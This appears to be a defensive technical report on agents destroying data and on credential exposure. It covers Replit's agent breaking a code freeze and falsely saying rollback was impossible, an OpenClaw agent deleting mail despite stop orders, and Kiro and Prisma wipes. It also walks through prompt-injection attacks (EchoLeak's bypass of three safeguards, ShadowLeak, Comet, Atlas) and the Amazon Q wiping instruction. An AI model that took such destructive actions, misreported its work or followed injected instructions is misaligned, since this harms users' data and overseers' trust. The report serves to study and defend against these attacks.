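Soft delete would have saved the most data with the least work from PocketOS. Someone would have had to notice the deletion before the data was permanently erased, but soft delete doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, on a developer choosing the right token or on anyone having tested a backup.

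#### Railway's 48-hour soft delete

Railway changed its API within a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announces that volume deletions sent through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions on the website already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. A reply in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that Railway changed the operation the agent had called.

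The delay doesn't cover every way to lose a volume's contents. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May. The reply explained the 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes, but apparently ruled it out for wiped volumes, which are emptied without being deleted. Railway also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so one request can remove even the monthly backups, which Railway's *Backups* says last 89 days.

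A restore can also fail within the 48 hours. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, an anonymous customer describes re-attaching a deleted volume to a service but failing to recover the data, which was only development data. Anyone relying on soft delete for production should first practise a restore on a spare database.

A 48-hour period is also short. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so it would have ended on Sunday afternoon. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its customers were using the database, but people might not notice the loss of an archive or a monthly payroll database until Monday. An alert that reaches a person at the weekend would help, as would a longer period that the agent's token can't shorten.

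Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and a choice of projects at login. His claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because a fixed list can still contain a harmful tool. The server also wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the agent still had a shell and could find the old token on disk.

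### Production databases mistaken for test databases

An agent can erase a database's contents without deleting the infrastructure it runs on. In July 2026, a developer on Reddit described how Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of his personal website within ten minutes. The site used Supabase, a database hosting service, and Prisma, which keeps a database's structure in line with an application's code. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the structure without supervision.

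The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable database in which it replays all earlier changes to the structure (migrations). Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had supplied the production database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option, so Prisma wiped the live site's data.

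All 22 tables were affected, including those holding the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations. Two newer tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, weren't in that set and disappeared altogether. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

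A person would have had difficulty catching this command, because "diff" usually names a comparison that changes nothing, and the danger was in the address given to one option. A filter that looks for words such as "drop" or "reset" would have let it through, but a database login without permission to drop tables would have stopped it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes the case as reported by the developer, whose Reddit post appears to be the only first-hand source. The explanation is credible because Prisma's documentation warns about this mistake. Madden has a commercial reason to stress it, since his post promotes Prisma 8, which has no shadow database or reset command.

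Madden also shows how a tool's error messages can lead an agent to destroy data. When older versions of Prisma stopped at a warning, the error message included the option to override it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to complete the command is likely to add that option. Madden attributes another loss, of 87 tables, to an agent that added such an option while a settings file pointed to production.

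The best-known case of this kind happened a year earlier on Replit, a service that builds and hosts applications from written instructions. Its customer Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes. Replit's agent changed the live database anyway and erased records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. In July 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent had apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

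The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent kept its permission to change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That separation would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had still ignored the freeze. It wouldn't protect someone who gives an agent the production database's address, as the Supabase developer did.

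PocketOS had separate environments, but the token worked in all of them. Separating databases limits an agent only if the logins are separate too.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December. People who spoke to the newspaper said that engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

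Amazon replied publicly that this was "user error, not AI error". The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon also disputed the scale of the event, saying it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one region.

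Both accounts can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent decided to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Without a published log of the session, outsiders can't tell how much Kiro decided alone or what the engineer had approved.

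Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, which would reduce the risk from both agents and engineers.

### A wiping instruction in Amazon Q

Mistakes caused all the losses so far, but an attacker could use the same permissions on purpose. In July 2025, someone got malicious code into the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds a coding assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor. The extension had close to a million installations, and AWS published the altered version, 1.84.0, as an official release.

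The attacker had used an access token with too many permissions in the extension's public build system to add the code to the source. The code was written to launch Amazon's command-line agent with its approval prompts turned off. It contained an instruction for an AI agent with file tools and a shell to restore the computer to a near-factory state, then look for saved AWS logins and use them to delete servers, storage buckets and user accounts.

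AWS said that a formatting error kept the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. It withdrew the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0. The attacker claimed to have made the code faulty deliberately, as a warning about Amazon's security, but nobody has verified this.

If the code had worked, the damage would have depended on what AWS login, if any, was saved on each computer. A developer with no saved login could have lost local files, while one with an administrator's login could also have lost the company's servers and databases, even without ever having given an agent a cloud tool. Whether backups survived would have depended on whether the same login could delete them.

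The instruction came with the product, so the user wouldn't have needed to open a malicious document or ask the assistant for anything. Checking the text an agent reads from outside would not have stopped the attack. Separate backups and a login without deletion rights would have limited the damage, as they would have in the accidents.

### How far to trust an agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* is more cautious about details that come from the chatbot.

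A model's explanation of its own tool calls should be treated with caution, because the model keeps no separate record of why it made them. When someone asks about an earlier call, the model generates an explanation from the text in its context, which includes the earlier calls, their results and the question. An angry question is likely to produce an apology, whatever the reason for the call. In experiments from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". This made models more likely to answer "A" to new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

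Some parts of an agent's explanation are easy to check. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's documented instructions and his own, and found them consistent. The session log should record whether the agent read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. But nobody can confirm from a log that the agent "guessed", and that it believed the volume belonged to staging is only a plausible hypothesis.

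Agents also make false statements about what happened, not just why. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

An agent can also wrongly report that it has deleted data. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's assistant said it had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots marked both changes as "Discarded", so the deletion had apparently never happened. Because that reply was also automated, the customer would still need to check the volume.

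Sometimes the agent's own explanation is the only evidence of how data was lost. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor found his Supabase database empty after he stopped a command. The agent said it had deleted the tables by accident while trying to reset an administrator's password. That could be right, but the post includes no command or log to support it, so the post is evidence only that the data disappeared during the session.

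The cloud provider's records are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account, because the agent doesn't write them. AWS CloudTrail records management requests with the time, the operation and the login that made them, and keeps a searchable history for 90 days by default. It doesn't record the SQL that runs inside a database. Many databases can log that themselves, but usually only if someone turned on logging beforehand, and the log has to be stored where it won't be deleted along with the database.

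## Credentials an agent can find and use

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a saved login. An agent's *granted* credentials are those somebody gave it for a purpose, such as the token its mail tool uses. Its *found* credentials are those that a person or program left on the machine for some other reason and that the agent's tools can reach. The token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database was a found credential.

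An inventory of an agent's tools covers the credentials the agent was given. Any other credentials it can find depend on how people have used the machine, so a reviewer has to look for those separately.

| Where the credential is | How an agent can get at it | What it often opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Any shell command or script that inherits them | AI services, databases, cloud accounts |
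| Configuration files, such as `.env` | A tool that reads or searches files | The same, including through old keys that nobody has cancelled |
| Command-line logins | Running `aws`, `gh` or `git`, which use the saved login automatically | Cloud accounts and code repositories |
| Browser sessions | A browser tool that uses the person's own browser profile | Every site where that person is signed in |
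| MCP settings | Reading the settings file, or calling the server's tools | The service behind each server |

Browser sessions are easy to overlook as credentials because they involve no visible key. After someone signs in, the browser stores a session cookie, which the site accepts in place of the password and usually the second login step. An agent that controls the person's own browser profile is signed in wherever that person is. Giving the agent a browser with an empty profile avoids this.

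To use a key it has found, an agent has to read the key and send it to a service. An agent with only `read_file` can't send it to a service, although the key still reaches the company that runs the model and any logs of the conversation. If the agent also has a tool for web requests, it can use the key. An agent with a shell can both read and send keys, so it effectively holds every credential its account can read, even if nobody intended that.

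Two harmless commands, run from the agent's own shell, show whether it has a saved login for GitHub or AWS and whose it is:

```sh
gh auth status                # the GitHub account and the token's scopes
aws sts get-caller-identity   # the AWS account, and the user or role
```

Developers' machines hold a lot of credentials. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) analyses what attackers collected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The 6,943 affected machines held 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 of them still worked when GitGuardian checked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would usually have left other copies. The report's text says about 30% of machines held more than ten secrets, but the counts in its chart give 44%. The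 sample contains only machines that installed an infected package, and 59% of them were build servers, so the figures don't describe ordinary office laptops.

Some developers also put keys in an agent's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises against this because attackers can often get a model to reveal its instructions.

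### What a token permits

A token's scope (the operations and resources it permits) can be much broader than the task requires, as it was for one token from Nx, an open-source tool for building software.

Nx keeps its code on GitHub, which can run automated jobs called workflows. One of Nx's workflows checked the title of each pull request, a proposed change to the code. GitHub gives every workflow run a token. In February 2023, GitHub made these tokens read-only by default, but only for new repositories. Nx's repository still had the original default, which let the tokens read and write. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* explains that in August 2025 an attacker ran commands inside the title check and took its token.

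| Operation | Token permitted it | Title check needed it | What the attacker did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a pull request | Yes | Yes | Nothing further |
| Create, change and delete branches (parallel versions of the code) | Yes | No | Added a branch with a malicious script, and deleted it afterwards |
| Start other workflows | Yes | No | Ran the workflow that publishes Nx, using the malicious script |
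| Delete records of workflow runs | Yes | No | Removed traces of the attack |

The last three rows are the difference between what the token permitted and what the task needed, and the attacker used all three. Two lines in the workflow's settings would have removed them:

```yaml
permissions:
  pull-requests: read
```

When a workflow lists its token's permissions, GitHub denies any permission not on the list. If the title check had listed only the permissions it needed, the attacker could still have run commands in it, but its token couldn't have started the publishing workflow, which had access to the much more valuable credential for releasing new versions of Nx.

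A token's scope limits where it works and what it allows, and both limits matter. Nx's token worked in only one repository but allowed nearly every operation there. Railway's project tokens, described in the previous section, have the same weakness.

### The confused deputy

A program with wide permissions can do harm even if nobody steals its credentials, by using them on behalf of someone who lacks those permissions. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics, and it let customers name a file for its debugging output. One customer entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records, even though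 the customer had no permission to change them.

An agent that several people share can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose a company adds an assistant to its Slack workspace and gives it one account that can read every folder in Google Drive, so that it can help every department. An intern asks it to summarise the plan for next year's redundancies. The assistant's request to Drive doesn't identify the intern, so Drive checks only whether the assistant's account can open the file, then returns the text.

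Many MCP servers use a credential set on the server itself. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* notes that such a credential comes without role-based access control, so everyone who uses the server gets the same access.

Instructing the model to refuse such requests is weak protection, because the model has to infer from text who is asking and what they may see. It is safer for the agent's framework to identify the person from their Slack login and use that person's own token. Drive would then reject the intern's request. This takes more work, since the software has to obtain, store and renew a token for each user. A simpler option is to limit the shared account to files that all its users can already open.

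Separate tokens don't remove every risk. If the head of personnel asks the assistant to summarise a job application that contains an injected instruction, the assistant may follow it with the head of personnel's access. The applicant is then using someone else's permissions, as the intern did. An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also carry information from one person's session into another's, a risk that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include in their survey.

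### Keys in MCP settings

MCP settings files have become a common place for keys because each server usually needs a login to the service behind it. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files in public GitHub repositories, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when detected. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings. A connection string usually contains the database's address, username and password, so it can be enough to read or change the records.

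Setup guides for popular servers contribute to the problem. Many show the key written directly into the settings file, and people who follow them may later publish that file with the rest of a project.

GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its counts are credible, but they cover only files that people published, and they can't show how common the mistake is without the total number of MCP configurations. The MCP files account for less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. The 8.8% figure probably understates the share of keys that worked, because many types of secret have no automatic test.

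GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies, 28% involved only tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. An assistant that can search a company's chat history may find working credentials there, even if the machine it runs on stores none.

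Agents can also spread secrets by writing them into code. In GitGuardian's data for 2025, 3.2% of public code changes that listed Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, about twice the overall rate of 1.5%. The gap had closed by December. GitGuardian suggests that a newer model or better working practices explain the improvement, but its data can't separate the two.

A different study looked at the kind of credential that MCP servers ask for. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, collected the README files (the introductory instructions) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. It judged that 88% of the servers needed credentials:

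| Credential the README mentions | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| API key or personal access token | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Some credential, but the model couldn't tell which type | 26.4% |

OAuth is a standard way for a person to give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password, and its access tokens usually expire. API keys and personal access tokens often keep working until somebody cancels them. Among the servers the model could classify, about 86% relied on these static keys.

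Skverer works for Astrix, which sells access control for AI agents, and his post introduces a product. His headline figure is 5,200 servers, but around 30% of the repositories were not real servers, which leaves roughly 3,700. The sample also favours popular projects. READMEs list what a user must supply, but not how long a key lasts or what it permits, and some personal access tokens have expiry dates and narrow scopes. The study is good evidence that static keys were far more common than OAuth in October 2025, but the percentages are rough, and a year of rapid growth has followed.

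Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services people want to connect don't offer it. To connect one of those services, the user has to give the MCP server a key.

### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of Nx, which had about 6 million installations a week. The malicious versions were available for four hours. Each one collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens from the computer that installed it. The malware also started any coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon that it found there, and directed the agent to look for other valuable files. It then used the GitHub login saved on the machine to publish the results in a new public repository on the victim's account.

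*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this way, and that Wiz or others confirmed over 2,000 different secrets as working. Wiz obtained the leaked data for over a thousand of the cases and used it to measure how much the agents contributed.

The AI agents contributed surprisingly little to the theft. Ordinary code that read the usual locations directly took most of the valuable data. About half of the victims had one of the agents installed. Claude refused in almost a quarter of the attempts, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of the attempts with that agent. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned about 15 harmless files. The agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files they located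 contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

Those results come from mid-2025 models, and a newer agent would probably search more thoroughly. Refusals are also unreliable, because they varied with the wording of the request. Gemini's folder restriction is the more useful result for someone configuring an agent, because it didn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

GitHub removed the public repositories, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. Attackers used some of them to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands more working credentials in those repositories. The share of leaked tokens that still worked fell to about 5% only when GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk, a few days after the attack.

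### Exposed OpenClaw installations

A personal assistant agent collects credentials in one place because it needs a login for every account it manages. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* reports that the configuration file of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, can contain keys for AI models and search services. It can also contain the token for OpenClaw's gateway, the component that controls the agent. Anyone who has that token and can connect to the gateway can control the agent as its administrator.

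By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. Many owners changed this so that they could use their assistant from elsewhere, and security companies began counting the installations that anyone on the internet could reach:

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, and later 135,000 |
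| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 63,070 |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified "exposed" installations by the title of their control page, but most of them still required a token for access. The higher early count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations sharing 28,663 internet addresses, and that 63% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable. SecurityScorecard linked only 1,493 installations to known vulnerabilities, so the 63% presumably uses a broader definition.

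The counts also don't establish a trend. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after February, but it compares one company's figure with another's. Censys data alone would suggest that exposure had tripled since January, but that comparison is also unreliable because Censys searched for different things each time. The scans establish only that tens of thousands of people put the control page of a highly privileged agent on the public internet within weeks of the agent becoming popular.

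Closing the port hides the control page, but the keys are still on the disk. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in OpenClaw workspaces that people had made public, including a token that gave access to all of one healthcare company's internal documentation. According to The Register, OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still stores its secrets unencrypted.

### Separate accounts, short-lived tokens and brokers

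The simplest improvement is to give the agent its own accounts. On its computer, the agent can run under a separate user account that can't read the owner's files, so it can't get at most of the credentials it would otherwise find. On each online service, it can have a separate login with only the permissions it needs. The owner can then tell from the service's logs which actions were the agent's, and can cancel the agent's access without losing their own. The benefit disappears if someone gives the new account wide permissions to save time, or if several people share it and the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its permissions for someone who doesn't have them.

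Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. If the GitHub tokens in the Nx attack had lasted an hour, few would have worked the next day. Nx no longer publishes with a stored token. Its workflow now authenticates to npm at each release, and a person has to approve the release with a second login step.

A token with broad permissions can be dangerous even if it expires quickly. GitHub cancels tokens like the one from Nx's title check when the job ends, but the attacker needed only a few minutes. PocketOS lost its database to a single request. Many programs also store a longer-lived refresh token that lets them obtain new access tokens, so the short life of an access token offers little protection if an agent can read the refresh token.

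Moving a key out of a settings file can also protect it less than it appears to. Skverer's post introduces a program that fetches a key from a secure store when an MCP server starts and passes it to the server as an environment variable. This keeps the key out of files that somebody might publish, but a shell running under the same account on the same machine can often still read it from the server's memory. Skverer acknowledges that the program doesn't limit what the key permits or make it expire sooner.

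A credential broker keeps the key away from the agent by running somewhere the agent can't read. The agent sends its request without the key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request. The `domain_secrets` setting in OpenAI's hosted shell works this way.

Like that setting, any broker that only adds the key leaves the agent free to misuse the access. Snyk notes that sandboxes have the same limit, since an agent whose job includes deleting email can delete the wrong email from inside one. The broker is also a tempting target because it holds everybody's keys. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery.ai, a service that hosts MCP servers, which exposed an overly powerful token. That token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers.

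A broker can do more than add the key. If it also checks what each request would do, it can make up for a service whose tokens are too broad. PocketOS needed a token only for managing domains, and Railway offered no such token. A broker for that job could look like this:

```python
ALLOWED = {"customDomainCreate", "customDomainDelete"}

def broker(operation, values):
    if operation not in ALLOWED:
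        raise PermissionError(operation)
    return send_to_railway(operation, values, token=load_token())
```

`send_to_railway` has to build the request itself from a fixed template for each operation. Railway's API receives every operation at one web address, so a rule that checked only the address would allow `volumeDelete`. With this broker, the agent could still remove the wrong domain and take a customer's site offline, but it couldn't use the token to delete a volume.

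| Remedy | If someone steals the agent's credential | If the agent misuses its access |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The thief gets only what that account permits | The account's permissions limit the damage, and the logs identify the agent |
| Short-lived token | The token soon stops working | No limit until the token expires |
| Broker that adds the key | The agent has no key to steal, but the broker does | The agent can do anything the key permits at the approved service |
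| Broker that also checks operations | The same | The agent can do only what the broker allows |

These measures protect new credentials, but not an old key that still works and was left in a forgotten file, as PocketOS's was. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting the file isn't enough, because other copies may exist. Someone has to cancel the key at the service that issued it, preferably before the agent first runs.

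## Messaging, email and browser tools

An agent connected to somebody's mailbox reads text from strangers, because anyone who knows the address can send it mail. It can also send data in the owner's name to any email address. An agent in a company's chat system, or one using a browser signed in to the owner's accounts, likewise reads text from strangers and can send data to others in the owner's name.

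OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses planted an email in a user's inbox. The email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, but it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

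The resignation letter leaked no secrets and deleted no files, but an agent that can send such a letter can still do damage that is hard to undo. Some mail systems can recall a message, but usually only within one organisation, and recall often fails even there.

### What a mail or chat connection permits

Gmail and Microsoft's mail service both divide access into permissions, which the owner or an administrator grants when connecting a program:

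| Permission | Read received mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete received mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash only |
| Gmail, full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |
| Microsoft `Mail.Read` | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
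| Microsoft `Mail.Send` | No | No | Yes | No |

Google has no permission for drafts alone, so any token that lets an agent write a draft in Gmail also lets it send one. Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending. Its description of *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a version of `Mail.ReadWrite` that also covers shared mailboxes, explicitly excludes sending. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a connector that requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, and the user sends each draft from Outlook. The agent's token can still delete mail. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, poiuytrez (2021) asked Microsoft for a permission to create messages without reading the mailbox, and got no replies.

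Many connectors request several permissions together. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* lists permissions for one connection that include reading, changing and sending mail, accessing shared mailboxes, and reading and changing the calendar. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation product n8n needed to send mail but not read it, yet Google detected requests for four more Gmail permissions, including full access. The user hadn't set these up and blamed n8n. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, Dishant's connector could send mail only after he also let it read and change the mailbox. He suspected that it saved each message as a draft first. A reviewer therefore has to read the permissions on the consent screen, since the connector's purpose doesn't reveal them.

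Google has expanded the set of tools in its MCP server for Gmail, which it opened to developers as a public preview in May 2026. An early list in Google's *MCP Reference* has ten tools, for searching and reading mail, writing drafts and managing labels. It has no tools for sending or deleting mail, but the labels that the model can apply include `TRASH`, so an agent could apparently discard messages by applying that label. A later document, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, lists 30 tools, including `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` and `trash_thread`. An agent's token may already have permitted sending before Google added these tools, because Gmail's drafting permissions include it. The server itself now requests a person's approval before sensitive actions such as sending.

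The later server also has `create_filter`, which needs a separate permission for mail settings. A filter acts on mail that hasn't arrived yet, and it keeps working after the agent loses its access. It could, for example, send every message from the bank straight to the trash.

Chat systems have similar permissions, plus one for managing members. In Slack, a new member of a channel can normally read its earlier messages, so an agent that adds the wrong person can disclose years of conversation without posting anything. Removing that person later doesn't undo the disclosure. Slack also has separate permissions for reading public channels, private channels and direct messages, and an assistant that answers questions about company policy rarely needs the last two.

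Companies can limit these connections centrally. In Google Workspace, work agents can by default request access to all of a company's Google data, but administrators can restrict an agent to specific permissions or block it.

### What a signed-in browser adds

A browser tool has no list of permissions. If it runs in the owner's own browser profile, it can act on every site where the owner is signed in. Giving a mail connector read-only access therefore provides little protection if the same agent can open the webmail page and press "Send".

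Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that a script on one page can't read the user's email in another tab. An agent can bypass this separation by reading both pages and copying text from one to the other. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated the problem in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Instructions on one site could lead the agent to act on others with the user's full privileges. The attacker didn't need to own the first site and could put the instructions in a Reddit comment. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) found four techniques for exploiting prompt injection in the same browser. Comet's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history could all give an attacker access to private data.

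OpenAI added a logged-out mode to Atlas, in which the agent can use websites but not the user's accounts. This is enough for research on public pages, but it rules out tasks such as checking an order or answering mail. According to a help page quoted in Futurism's *Agent Grift*, the agent isn't logged in to any account without the user's specific approval, and can't use saved passwords. OpenAI's security chief, whom Willison quotes, considers logged-in mode most suitable for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. But even a trusted site can be full of text written by strangers. Gmail is reputable, yet the planted resignation letter would have arrived through a mailbox like it. For a task that needs one account, a separate browser profile signed in only to that site prevents an injected instruction from reaching the user's other accounts.

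### The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can damage a mailbox even when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment and safety, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her email. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of messages.

Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a framework shortens a conversation to make room in the model's context, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. Yue says the agent lost her instruction at that point.

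Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini where it was running and, according to HackerNoon, killed all the processes.

The deletion is better established than its cause. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction removed the instruction. Yue told another user that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

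Under either explanation, the agent kept its permission to delete mail, just as Replit's agent kept its database access during the code freeze. The task was to read mail and suggest deletions, so the `gmail.readonly` scope would have been enough. If the agent's token had been limited to that scope, Gmail would have rejected every deletion, whatever had happened to the instruction. Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access after approving the list.

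The screenshots also show that the agent used its shell tool to run a command-line program for Gmail, so it did not need a dedicated tool for deleting mail. The messages could probably be recovered, since the commands moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable because the model may not follow the message, and the framework may not pass it on until a series of tool calls has finished. Cancelling the agent's access on the mail provider's account page doesn't depend on the model and can be done from a phone. Anyone giving an agent a mailbox should find that page beforehand.

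### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer questions, had a flaw that could leak data even though the assistant couldn't send email by itself. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the underlying weakness an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that untrusted external text leads the model to misuse internal data.

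The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email along with internal material, instructions in the email could make Copilot's answer include an image link whose address contained some of the internal data. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent that data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and would at most have noticed a broken image. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

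Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past three safeguards. A classifier missed the injected instructions because the email read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed links written in one particular way. Images could load only from a list of approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request.

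Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

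Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to take real data out of a working product, but that depends on what counts as first. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that let an email make the assistant gather inbox data and put it into a link. The user had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says its author reported a leak that needed no click to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Aim Labs makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take out only limited data.

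ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The researchers Nakibly and Babo showed that hidden text in an email could make the agent look up personal details in the inbox and open a web address containing them. The Record reports that the attack left no trace on the customer's network because the request came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI received the report in June and fixed the flaw in early August, and no campaign against real victims is known.

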